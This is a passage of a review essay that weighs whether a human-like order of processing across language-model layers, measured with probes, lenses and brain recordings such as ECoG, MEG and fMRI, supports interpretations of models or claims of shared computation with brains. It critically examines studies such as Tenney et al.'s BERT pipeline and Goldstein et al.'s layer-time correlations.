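# When a human-like processing order in an AI model is evidence, and of what

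## Processing order in people and in neural networks, and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. It processes each word in a few dozen successive steps, called layers. A person takes several hundred milliseconds to process a word they hear, and their brain activity keeps changing throughout. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) reported in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* that later layers of the models GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 best matched later moments of brain activity in people listening to a story.

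If the finding holds, it may be evidence for some of the conclusions drawn from it but not others. Goldstein and colleagues read it as a sign that models and brains share principles of computation. Other researchers use a human-like order to support a description of what particular layers do, which can easily lead to the expectation that the model will behave like a person or that people can trust it.

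Processing order is the sequence in which a system makes different kinds of information available or uses them, across layers in a network or over time in a person. Most tools that researchers apply to networks detect only whether information is available, not whether the network uses it.

### How a transformer processes a word

Most current language models are transformers. The network first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers. Every layer then reads the current list, computes an update and adds it back. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, the running representation after layer $\ell$ is

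$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the representation once the attention update is in. Attention carries information between words. For each word it computes a set of weights over the other words in view and adds a weighted mix of their contents, which is how "bank" can end up with a different representation after "river" than after "savings". The MLP, a small network inside the layer, then transforms each word's representation separately. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 only the current and earlier words are in view. BERT, an older model that still appears in many brain studies, has access to the words on both sides.

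A network's layers run in a fixed order, so only the information each layer carries needs to be measured. Layers add to the representation, so information present after layer 5 may still be readable after layer 30. Finding a property at some depth therefore doesn't show at which depth the network computed it.

### Reading order inside a network

One widely used tool is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a given property from a network's internal activity. To find out where a model represents parts of speech, she collects $h_\ell$ for many words whose part of speech she already knows and fits

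$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the learned weights and $g$ converts the raw output into a prediction. She trains a separate probe for each layer and repeats the exercise for a second property, such as whether a name refers to a person or a place. If accuracy on parts of speech climbs in early layers and accuracy on names climbs later, she has a processing order.

A probe may reach high accuracy because its classifier is flexible enough to learn almost any labelling. Barez and colleagues describe a standard correction, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is called the probe's selectivity. Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. Testing whether later layers use it requires an intervention, which means changing the internal activity and observing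 the effect on the output.

Two other tools read a prediction from a middle layer instead of a property that the researcher has picked in advance. At the end of a normal run, the network multiplies its last representation by a matrix $W_U$ to give every word in its vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies that matrix early:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell.$$

Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model processing the sequence A B C A B. The correct continuation, C, might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and reach first place only at the end. The weakness of the method is that middle layers may hold information in a format that $W_U$ does not fit. The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer,

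$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell),$$

with $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ chosen to bring the resulting prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. For a study of order this is a mixed blessing. The training rewards a good guess at the end result, so an answer can appear to arrive early while the intermediate steps drop out of sight.

### Timing in people

Reading times are the simplest human measure. In self-paced reading, a participant presses a button to bring up each new word. Eye trackers measure first-pass gaze duration, the time from the first look at a word until the eyes move to another, typically around 200 milliseconds. In the slower Maze task, the participant chooses the plausible continuation of a sentence from two candidates. Psychologists often sort eye-tracking measures into early ones, such as gaze duration, which they associate with recognising a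 word, and late ones, such as the rate at which readers look back, which they associate with fitting the word into the sentence. This division is rough, since Wong, Reichle and Veldre (2024) found in their review, *Prediction in reading*, that a word's predictability affects both kinds.

Electrodes on the scalp (EEG) also pick up the N400, a negative deflection in voltage that peaks roughly 400 milliseconds after a word appears. It is larger when the word is unexpected or fits its context badly. According to *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, some researchers think the N400 reflects the difficulty of integrating the word into its context, while others think it reflects the retrieval of whatever part of the word's meaning the context had not already activated. Matching a model's layer to the N400 therefore links the layer to a time in the brain's processing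 but does not show which operation the layer corresponds to.

Researchers connect such measures to language models through surprisal, the negative log probability that a model gives to a word in its context:

$$\mathrm{surprisal}(w_t) = -\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}).$$

With logarithms to base 2, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and a word with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The measure is based on the theory that people spend more effort on words they did not expect. A lens makes it possible to calculate surprisal separately at every layer. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) tested which layers' surprisal values best predict reading times and N400 size, after allowing for word length, word frequency and the surprisal of the two preceding words. Earlier layers tended to predict gaze durations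 better, while later layers tended to do so for the Maze task and the N400, although the N400 datasets did not all agree.

Direct brain recordings differ greatly in what they can show about order. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures neurons' weak magnetic fields from outside the head. It has millisecond timing but only moderate spatial precision, and Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linguistics and human brain* that it largely misses some parts of the cortex, including the outer folds of the inferior frontal gyrus, a region central to language. Electrocorticography (ECoG) avoids that problem by placing electrodes directly on the cortex, but only patients who need brain surgery can take part, and their doctors decide where the electrodes go. Goldstein and colleagues recorded from nine people with epilepsy through 1,339 electrodes, 93 of which supplied the data for the four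 language areas in their analysis.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates activity to within millimetres by tracking blood oxygen, but the signal peaks 6 to 8 seconds after the neurons have fired. The story in the ECoG study ran at nearly three words a second (about 5,000 words in 30 minutes), so by the time the fMRI signal for one word had peaked, a listener would have heard around twenty more. fMRI can therefore show where a layer's information has a counterpart in the brain, but it cannot resolve the order of steps within a single word.

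### From network activity to brain activity

An encoding model links the two kinds of data. It is a regression, usually linear, that predicts brain activity from a network's internal activity. In the ECoG study the researchers ran the story through the language model, took each word's representation at each layer and compressed it to 50 numbers. Call the result $x_{\ell,w}$ for layer $\ell$ and word $w$, and let $y_{e,\tau,w}$ be the activity at electrode $e$ at a lag of $\tau$ milliseconds from the start of the word. The encoding model is

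$$\hat{y}_{e,\tau,w} = \beta_{e,\ell,\tau} \cdot x_{\ell,w} + b_{e,\ell,\tau},$$

and its score is the correlation, across words, between predicted and recorded activity:

$$r_e(\ell,\tau) = \mathrm{corr}_w(\hat{y}_{e,\tau,w},\, y_{e,\tau,w}).$$

The researchers fitted the weights $\beta$ on nine tenths of the words and predicted the remaining tenth, repeating this for each tenth. They did this for lags from two seconds before the word to two seconds after it, in steps of 25 milliseconds. With 161 lags and the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, this took 7,728 regressions per electrode. Each value of $y$ is an average over a 200-millisecond window, so neighbouring lags share most of their signal and the data's time resolution is coarser than the 25-millisecond steps.

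Averaged over the electrodes in a brain area, the scores trace a curve over time for each layer, and each curve has a peak. The layer-time correlation is the correlation between a layer's depth and the moment of its peak. Goldstein and colleagues call it the "lag-layer correlation". Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, call their version the "temporal score" and compute it from MEG with the regression running the other way, from brain to network:

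$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - X_t W\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2.$$

Here $X_t$ holds the sensor readings at time $t$, $Y$ holds the layer's activity, and the penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small so that the regression does not fit noise. This group also defines the time of best match differently, as the midpoint of the window in which a layer's score stays within 5% of its maximum. The two groups' correlations are conceptually similar, but their peak times in milliseconds are not interchangeable.

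A brain score answers a separate question, namely how well network activity and brain activity predict each other on held-out data. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the usual form for encoding models:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{S_i}{NC_i}.$$

$S_i$ is the correlation between prediction and recording for electrode, sensor or brain location $i$, and $NC_i$ is its noise ceiling, the highest correlation any model could reach given the noise in the recording. If a single recording contains as much noise as signal, the ceiling is $\sqrt{1/2}$, about 0.71, and dividing a raw correlation of 0.35 by it gives a score of about 0.5. Maier and colleagues found that common methods underestimate the ceiling in various settings, which makes the scores too high.

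The layer-time correlation uses only the time at which each layer's brain score peaks, so a layer that predicts brain activity badly counts as much as one that predicts it well. Layers with high brain scores can also all peak at the same moment.

### Three comparisons

Claims that a network has a human-like order rest on at least three kinds of comparison, and papers often run them together.

One way to study processing order is to compare a model's layers with a theory of stages, such as the view that people identify words before they work out what a sentence means. This doesn't require human data. A recent example is *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026). Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage. The study found the widest gap between its semantic and phonological measures at layer 22 of LLaVA, a model that takes in images as well as text.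 It then identified layer 22 as a semantic layer by citing earlier probing studies, mostly of other models, in which syntax came before meaning. That interpretation therefore depends partly on assuming the same order in LLaVA. The human stages are also less settled than a list of them suggests. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), neuroscientists understand the brain's processing stages much better for vision than for language.

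The layer-time studies compare a network's layers with brain activity at different moments. This is the only one of the three comparisons that measures order in people directly, and it requires MEG, EEG or electrodes on the cortex.

A third group of studies compares layers with brain regions, assuming that information travels from sensory areas up to areas that handle meaning. Several fMRI papers have reported that deeper layers best predict higher regions. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, looked for that pattern in 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. They divided the brain into 416 regions and found that the map of well-predicted regions barely changed from layer to layer. This is evidence against a general match between depth and region,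 but not against the layer-time results. fMRI is too slow to test those, and Goldstein and colleagues found their sequence inside single areas, where a map of regions would not reveal it.

### Four conclusions

The most modest conclusion is that an interpretation of the model is right, for example that layer 22 handles meaning. This claim is about one network, and findings about people are used only to form expectations about it.

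A stronger conclusion is that the model computes as people do, meaning that both reach their outputs through the same intermediate steps, each causing the next. Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, argues that a match between representations can narrow down the hypotheses about mechanism but cannot by itself identify one. Zhang and colleagues are more enthusiastic about such matches but still ask for behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence before anyone draws conclusions about mechanism; a matching processing order provides some of the temporal evidence.

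Earlier studies had found that the final predictions of larger language models fit human reading times worse than those of smaller ones. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that inner layers of the larger models fit those times at least as well as the smaller models did. So a model can have a human-like inner stage and still produce less human-like output, which makes a match in the middle layers a poor guide to the final output.

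Readers may mistakenly draw the last conclusion, that the model is safe, because "alignment" has two meanings. Neuroscientists use it for measured similarity between a network's internal activity and brain activity (brain-model alignment). In AI safety, it refers to the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend (AI alignment). Human language processing does not prevent people from lying, and a model could likewise score highly on brain-model alignment without pursuing what its designers or users intend.

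How strongly a match in order supports one of these conclusions over a rival explanation depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the match if the conclusion is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. If the ratio is near 1, the match gives almost no reason to prefer the conclusion to its rival.

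## The view that a human-like order supports an interpretation of a model

Psychologists and linguists developed their theories of language and emotion by studying people, mostly before anyone had trained a transformer. Training rewards a language model only for predicting words and does not require it to process grammar before meaning. If the model's processing still matches the stages of a human theory, in the expected order, then on this view the match is a reason to think that the stages are really there, because nobody built them in.

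The argument has force because an analyst could describe a layer's activity, which is a list of thousands of numbers, in many ways, and a theory fixed in advance removes much of that freedom. If the theory predicts the order of five stages, there are 120 possible orders. If all of them were equally likely, the predicted order would appear by chance 1 time in 120, so a complete match has a likelihood ratio of up to 120 against chance. The ratio may be close to 1 against the explanation that networks compute easy properties before hard ones, because that explanation predicts much the same order.

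Theories of human psychology also supply hypotheses precise enough to be proved wrong. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, point out that psychologists design experiments to separate rival hypotheses, so a few contrasts provide most of the evidence. Appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how people evaluate their situation, offers such a contrast. A bad event tends to produce guilt in someone who feels responsible for it and anger in someone who blames another person. A researcher who thinks she has found a model's representation of responsibility can therefore predict how the model's answers should change when she alters that representation. Shah and colleagues are concerned with using models to explain human thinking, but their advice also applies to using human theories to interpret models. They treat a match between the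 two as a starting point, and ask for interventions and comparisons with rival models before anyone calls it an explanation.

The linguist Philip Resnik compares language models to boxes belonging to aliens and asks why anyone would expect the mechanisms inside to correspond to those of the human mind. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to Resnik and other commentators, accepts the comparison and grants that convergence is possible but not guaranteed. It relies on a growing number of studies that have found representations inside networks resembling those of linguistic theory. The best-known result about the order of these representations dates from 2019.

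### The BERT study

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes on a 24-layer version of BERT to perform eight labelling tasks. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) Six of the tasks were:

- parts of speech, such as noun or verb
- constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence
- dependencies, the grammatical links between words, such as that between a verb and its subject
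- entities, such as people, places and organisations
- semantic roles, or who did what to whom
- coreference, or which expressions refer to the same thing

The other two tasks concerned finer properties of the participants in an event and the relation between two nouns. Each probe received only BERT's representations of the words to be labelled, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from those representations. The researchers also kept BERT's weights fixed, so training the probes could not change the representations to suit the tasks.

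They used two measures of where BERT solves a task. For the first, a probe had access to all the layers at once and learned how much weight to give each:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}.$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the representation of word $i$ at layer $\ell$, $\gamma$ is a scaling factor, and the mixing weights $s^{(\ell)}$ are positive and add up to 1. The "centre of gravity", $\sum_\ell \ell\, s^{(\ell)}$, is the average layer the probe relied on.

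The second measure, cumulative scoring, used a series of probes. The first had access only to the input representations, the next to those and layer 1, and so on up to layer 24. The gain from each added layer is

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)}),$$

and the "expected layer" is the average of the layer numbers, weighted by those gains:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}.$$

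If accuracy rises by 10 points at layer 1, 5 points at layer 2 and 5 points at layer 10, the expected layer is 3.5, even though layers 3 and 4 added nothing.

Tenney and colleagues reported the same progression on both measures: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, coreference. A 12-layer BERT gave the same general order at similar relative depths. The other three of the eight tasks fitted this order less well. The abstract places entities between parsing and semantic roles, but the probes solved many entity examples at layer 1 and the rest over a long stretch of later layers. The mixing weights for the last two tasks were close to uniform, so those tasks had no clear location. ELMo, an older network with only two layers above its word representations, showed no comparable sequence because its first layer was the most informative for every task.

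The two measures also gave different depths. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to shortcuts, since many labels are easy to guess from shallow statistics. Without context from BERT, the probes still got 89% of parts of speech right.

The researchers then followed the probes' predictions through the layers for individual sentences chosen for their ambiguity. In a baseball report beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", early probes labelled Toronto as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the team, only after the probes had identified Toronto as the one getting "smoked". The semantic role therefore came before the entity type, the reverse of the order in the abstract. In another sentence, the probes first labelled "today" as a common noun and a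 date, and later as part of "China Today", the name of a television network. Its part of speech changed late, although part of speech is supposedly settled first. Tenney and colleagues write that BERT often departs from the average order in this way, though they did not count how often.

An average order therefore does not describe the steps BERT takes on a given sentence, which someone needs to know to explain a particular output.

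### Where the pipeline came from

The "classical pipeline" of the title was a software design that Tenney and colleagues took from systems such as Stanford's CoreNLP toolkit of 2014, in which separate programs run in sequence and later ones use the results of earlier ones. The order reflects what each program needs as input. It was not based on measurements of people, and Tenney and colleagues presented no human data.

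The pipeline does come partly from psychology. *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) traces it to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when engineers' reliance on formal logic coincided with psychological theories that divided sentence processing into separate modules. The pioneers of machine translation had also divided analysis into stages, but they tried to carry ambiguities forward instead of resolving them at each stage. Psychologists soon qualified the modular theories, describing human processing as flexible and even opportunistic.

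The argument from independence still holds despite this history, because nobody designed CoreNLP with BERT in mind. However, BERT matched a piece of software, so probing results of this kind cannot by themselves connect a layer to a stage of human processing. The aphasia study relied on such results to label layer 22.

### Testing the order again

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the analysis in Dutch with two 12-layer models, a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one trained on 104 languages. Across four tasks, both models showed roughly the order reported for English. De Vries and colleagues give that English order as parts of speech, entities, dependencies and coreference, but the abstract of the original study lists parsing before entities. Apparently the position of entities can vary without anyone concluding that the pipeline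 has failed.

They also examined parts of speech more closely by training a separate probe on each layer and on the input representations of both models, 26 probes in all. Every probe was right on 85% of the words in the test set. Among the remaining 1,720 words, the patterns varied by word class. Scores for classes such as determiners and pronouns rose for about six layers and then levelled off. Verbs kept improving for more layers than nouns did, and adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in later layers. Some words went from right to wrong and back. For example, the Dutch conjunction "maar" ("but") was labelled an adverb at layers 4, 5 and 10 of the Dutch model. So although part-of-speech tagging has a best layer on average, the network doesn't do it at any single depth.

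Niu and colleagues tested whether the published order holds up statistically. They began with another 2019 study, in which Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah concluded that BERT holds surface information in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Niu and colleagues compared each task's best layer with its place in this proposed order using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of items and around 0 when they are unrelated. They found a $\tau$ of 0.596, which fell to 0.269 when they excluded the two surface tasks, sentence length and word content.

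Niu and colleagues then built a new probe, GridLoc, which learns for each sentence how much weight to give to every layer and every word position. Over 20 random starting points and 30 rounds of training for each, $\tau$ was 0.503 with the surface tasks and 0.134 without them. The surface tasks sat lower in the network, but depth hardly separated syntax from semantics. The layer with the most weight varied between sentences and random starts. The weights on word positions were far more stable. To determine tense, for example, the probe relied on the verb or its ending at almost every layer. Niu and colleagues concluded that BERT does have linguistic structure, but that layer depth is a poor way to describe it.

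One weakness of this test is that its "semantic" tasks include tense and whether the subject is singular or plural, which are arguably matters of grammar. A reviewer raised this objection, and Niu and colleagues agreed. Putting tasks in the wrong category would make a syntax-before-semantics order harder to detect even if BERT had one, so the low $\tau$ is stronger evidence against the conclusion of Jawahar and colleagues than against any such order.

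In the study by Tenney and colleagues, the match with the pipeline order depended on the measure. Across all eight tasks, the expected layer correlated very strongly with that order ($r = 0.933$), while the centre of gravity correlated only weakly ($r = 0.319$, $p = 0.44$). The weak correlation may be partly due to tasks that Tenney and colleagues had left out of their sequence. The strong correlation is also problematic, because the expected layer depends on how evenly a task's gains are spread. A task whose gains are spread evenly over 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5, the midpoint. Gains on the semantic tasks were more evenly spread, which is enough to give them a later expected layer than tasks whose gains come early. Niu and colleagues called the pipeline claim "at best, inconclusive". They argued that the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information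 running in parallel through the whole network.

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) later found a weaker version of the order in a much larger model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, they describe syntax followed by semantics as the "emergent consensus" about language models and say that their results partly confirm it. They compared the model's representations of paired sentences. Some pairs had the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, and others were paraphrases. On a similarity scale where 0 means unrelated, the pairs with matching parts of speech scored above 0.7 at every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high from the central layers until almost the end.

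So information about meaning became available later, but it did not replace the grammatical information. The early grammatical similarity may also involve little parsing, because Acevedo and colleagues matched sentences by their parts of speech, most of which the BERT study had found could be identified from the words alone. Their removal experiment is more suggestive. Subtracting the component that a sentence shared with its translations hardly affected the grammatical similarity, whereas subtracting the component it shared with grammatically similar sentences had a larger effect on the similarity in meaning. One would expect this asymmetry if meaning depends on grammar more than the reverse, but it does not show which the network computes first.

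Researchers still treat it as established that early layers hold local, surface-level information and later ones more abstract information. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) cites both 2019 studies for this claim. But the evidence comes from a narrow range of models. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers and found that BERT alone accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants for 58%. Only 19% of the studies used interventions.

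### Theories of learning and emotion

More recent studies have looked inside models for concepts from psychological and educational theories. These theories are at least about people, but few specify what happens first.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) gave four models 1,128 exam-style questions, 188 for each of the six levels in Bloom's taxonomy of educational goals (remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create). They trained a probe at every layer to identify a question's level. Accuracy first reached 90% at layer 2 of a Qwen model, layer 4 of both a Llama model and a DeepSeek model derived from Llama, and layer 11 of a Gemma model.

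The study measured when a network distinguishes six kinds of question, not whether it performs recall before analysis. Probes could first read all six from the same early stretch of layers. Much of the signal was also in the wording, since questions that ask for recall tend to use verbs like "define" and questions that ask for creation tend to use verbs like "design". A classifier using only weighted word counts reached 73% accuracy, against 17% for guessing. That gain over chance is about three quarters of the probes' gain.

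Raimondi and Gabbrielli base their claim of a human-like hierarchy on the probes' mistakes, which mostly fell on neighbouring levels, while the word-count classifier's mistakes were more scattered. But they note that human assessors also struggle to tell neighbouring levels apart, and the labels came from human assessors. If the assessors confused neighbouring levels when labelling, a probe will appear to confuse them too. Probes can read the labels early even if the taxonomy is wrong, but calling what they read "cognitive complexity" assumes the taxonomy is right.

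Appraisal theory comes closer to a claim about order, because it holds that evaluating a situation gives rise to the emotion. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, used 6,800 short descriptions of events. The writers of these descriptions had reported their emotion and rated 23 appraisals, such as how pleasant the event was and who was responsible for it. The researchers asked ten models to name the writer's emotion and analysed the cases each model got right. Probes for emotion improved up to the middle layers and then levelled off, at about layer 10 of 16 in the smallest Llama model. Replacing activity in the middle layers also changed the emotion the models named, so the finding about these layers depends neither on probes alone nor on appraisal theory.

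Tak and colleagues used the theory in their next step. In the small Llama model, they found that the directions representing appraisals and emotions were related in plausible ways. For instance, pleasantness was close to joy. Adding the pleasantness direction at layer 9 made the model answer "joy" and "pride" more often, and reducing the direction for other people's responsibility produced more "guilt". The theory's predictions about these effects could have failed, and they are the best example among these studies of a human theory guiding a test.

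The results from Tak and colleagues do not show that appraisal comes before emotion in the model. They assumed that order from the theory, and their probes give it little support. Appraisals were not linearly readable in early layers and became strongly readable towards the final ones, while the readability of emotion had already levelled off in the middle layers. The appraisal and emotion directions were most strongly related in the early layers, but pleasant events and joyful writers go together in the data, so the two probes could have similar directions because they pick up the same words. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals might merely correlate with emotions in the model, or that emotion might influence appraisal.

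Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, did compare the influence of two factors across layers. Their subject was the jealousy people feel when someone else outdoes them. From the psychological literature they took two causes: superiority, meaning that the other person did better, and relevance, meaning that the activity matters to one's self-image. They describe superiority as the trigger and relevance as the amplifier. In eight models they extracted a direction for jealousy and for each cause, plus one for the day of the week as a placebo. At each of the middle and late layers they then fitted

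$$J \approx \beta_0 + \beta_S S + \beta_R R + \beta_W W,$$

where $J$ is the model's internal jealousy score for a story and $S$, $R$ and $W$ are its scores for superiority, relevance and weekday.

The weekday had almost no weight, which suggests that the method does not find structure everywhere. Only the three Qwen models showed the predicted order, with more weight on superiority first and on relevance later. The two Llama and three Gemma models gave relevance more weight from the start. Shou and Guan still judged the models broadly consistent with human psychology, because the weight of relevance grew relative to that of superiority in all eight. That is a looser prediction than the one five of the eight models failed, and it raises a concern about confirmation bias, which a later section discusses.

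The human evidence consists of ratings and recollections, so it could not have settled the order anyway. In one experiment that Shou and Guan cite, envy rose from 1.0 to 2.1 when someone else did better in an unimportant area, and to 4.0 when the area was important. These ratings support the idea that superiority is a condition for envy, but they do not show that people register superiority before relevance.

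The equation is also a poor test of a trigger and an amplifier. Shou and Guan gave their stories reference labels by a rule taken from the theory: jealousy is 5 if both causes are present, 2 if only superiority is, and 1 otherwise. With $S$ and $R$ as 0 or 1, that rule is

$$J = 1 + S + 3SR.$$

In the labelling rule, relevance matters only through the product $SR$, which the fitted equation leaves out. The labels did not determine the fitted weights, so the study is not circular there, but the models' agreement with the labels shows agreement with the theory rather than with people's reported jealousy. If the four combinations are equally common, an equation without the product still explains 79% of the variation in the labels, so a good fit cannot distinguish amplification from simple addition. The rule also gives superiority a larger average effect than relevance (2.5 points against 1.5),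 whereas in the models' final layers relevance had caught up with superiority or overtaken it. Adding the product to the regression would directly test whether relevance amplifies the effect of superiority. Testing the order would require measuring when people register each cause.

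## The view that matching order in models and brains shows shared computation

The layer-time studies measure when processing happens in people, and the researchers who ran them use a match to support a claim about brains as well as models. Raugel and colleagues compare models and brains to bats and birds, which evolved wings independently. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, use the example of the camera-like eye, which evolved separately in vertebrates and in cephalopods such as the octopus. Biologists call this convergent evolution and explain it by the problem both lineages had to solve.

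The argument about language has the same form. Models like GPT-2 XL learn only from text, and Goldstein and colleagues estimate that they see as much of it as a person would hear in hundreds or thousands of years. Children learn from far less speech, in the company of other people. Nobody trained these models to match brain recordings. If models and brains still produce their representations in the same order, chance is a poor explanation. A better explanation, on this view, is that understanding language well takes roughly those steps in roughly that order.

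The comparison with wings also shows that the conclusion might mean little. Bat and bird wings both produce lift, but a bat's wing is skin stretched over long fingers, while a bird's is feathers on an arm with few fingers left, so the anatomy of one is a bad guide to the anatomy of the other. Models and brains could likewise pass through similar stages but carry them out differently. They would then not share a computation in the strict sense, which requires that the same steps also cause one another.

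The view makes testable predictions. Untrained networks should lack the order because they haven't learned to solve any task yet. The order should be clearer in better models, and it should appear in networks of different designs.

### Convergence before the layer-time studies

Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, proposed a testable definition of convergence, in which models converge on the brain if their brain scores rise as they get better at predicting words. Under this definition, a good score before training is luck. They trained 36 small transformers on Dutch Wikipedia, saved each one at about 100 points during training, and compared the saved models with fMRI and MEG recordings of 102 people reading Dutch sentences. Brain scores rose with word-prediction accuracy, with a correlation of 0.77 for MEG and 0.57 for fMRI.

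However, the convergence was only partial. Untrained networks already had an average MEG score of 0.018, nearly half of the 0.039 that next-word predictors reached at their peak. The best word predictors scored lower than slightly less accurate ones. Caucheteux and King speculate that the brain's task is not quite word prediction, so models eventually become too specialised in predicting words.

Shen and colleagues reported that brain-model alignment kept rising, with diminishing returns, in 36 language models of up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns). Alignment correlated at 0.89 with the models' results on a collection of standard tests. In two families of models followed through training, it improved before performance did. But the people in the fMRI scanner were looking at photographs, while the language models processed captions of those photographs.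 The results therefore concern what models and brains represent, and cannot show the order in which either processes a sentence.

Caucheteux and King did have evidence on timing. They compared the MEG signal with a vision network's representation of the printed word, a language model's representation of the word without context, and a middle layer that combines the word with its context. The vision network's match peaked about 100 milliseconds after the word appeared. Adding the word representation improved the match most at about 400 milliseconds, and adding the middle layer improved it further, most at about one second. This is a plausible order for seeing a word, recognising it and combining it with its context, but the first stage comes from a separate network. It was still unclear whether the layers of a single language model follow the brain's timing.

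### Nine patients and one story

Goldstein and colleagues studied that question using recordings from nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. Seven of the nine had electrodes in the four areas of interest. The researchers measured activity between 70 and 200 hertz, which closely tracks the firing of nearby neurons. To avoid choosing electrodes that happened to suit GPT-2 XL, they selected those whose activity they could predict from GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context.

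They also made sure the model had no more information than the listener. For each word in the story, they used GPT-2 XL's activity at the preceding word, when the network is predicting what comes next. If the story contained "the monkey ate a banana", they would pair the brain's response to "banana" with the network's activity at "a". At that point, the early layers mostly carry information about "a", and the late layers carry more about the word the model expects.

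The main analysis covered the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL had ranked as the most likely continuation, 36% of the total. The researchers fitted their regressions for all 48 layers and calculated the layer-time correlation in each brain area. They repeated this for 1,808 words that were not among the model's top five guesses. The correlations were:

| Brain area | Electrodes | Predicted words | Unpredicted words |
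|---|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus | 28 | no clear pattern (rank correlation −0.24) | −0.10 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

The middle superior temporal gyrus lies near the early auditory cortex, and Goldstein and colleagues suggest that it lacks the pattern because it handles speech sounds more than words. Its brain scores were particularly strong, so poor recordings are unlikely to explain the missing pattern. The absence helps their case because, if the regression method produced an orderly sequence from any data, it should have produced one here too.

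In the temporal pole, the peak for layer 1 came about 100 milliseconds before the start of the word, and the peak for layer 48 came about 400 milliseconds after it. The spread of peak times was smaller in the anterior superior temporal gyrus and smaller still in the middle superior temporal gyrus. This fits earlier evidence that areas further from the auditory cortex accumulate information over longer stretches of speech.

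In the inferior frontal gyrus, layer 22 had the highest average score, so the other layers might have predicted brain activity only to the extent that they resembled it. To check this, the researchers subtracted from each layer the component it shared with layer 22 and found the same temporal order in what was left. They also replicated the main results with the 32 layers of Llama 2.

A correlation of 0.85 supports a general tendency for later layers to peak later, but it cannot show that the brain has 48 steps, or even ten. If the first 24 layers all peaked at one moment and the last 24 at a later one, the correlation would be about 0.87. Goldstein and colleagues note that some groups of layers did peak together, possibly because the timing measurements were too coarse to separate them.

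The results for unpredicted words are the weakest part of the study. The findings held for these words in the inferior frontal gyrus and, less strongly, in the temporal pole, but the correlation in the anterior superior temporal gyrus fell from 0.92 for predicted words to 0.09 for unpredicted ones. Goldstein and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that the findings held for both. People also understand surprising words, so a shared way of processing language should cover them.

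In April 2026, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues published an *Author Correction* because the coloured plots in the figure comparing the four areas had rendered incorrectly. The correction does not affect any of these numbers.

### The control with artificial layers

A sequence like this could have a mundane explanation. Early layers mostly carry the previous word and late layers the predicted one, and the brain responds to the previous word first. Deeper layers would therefore match later brain activity even if the layers in between only faded from one word to the other.

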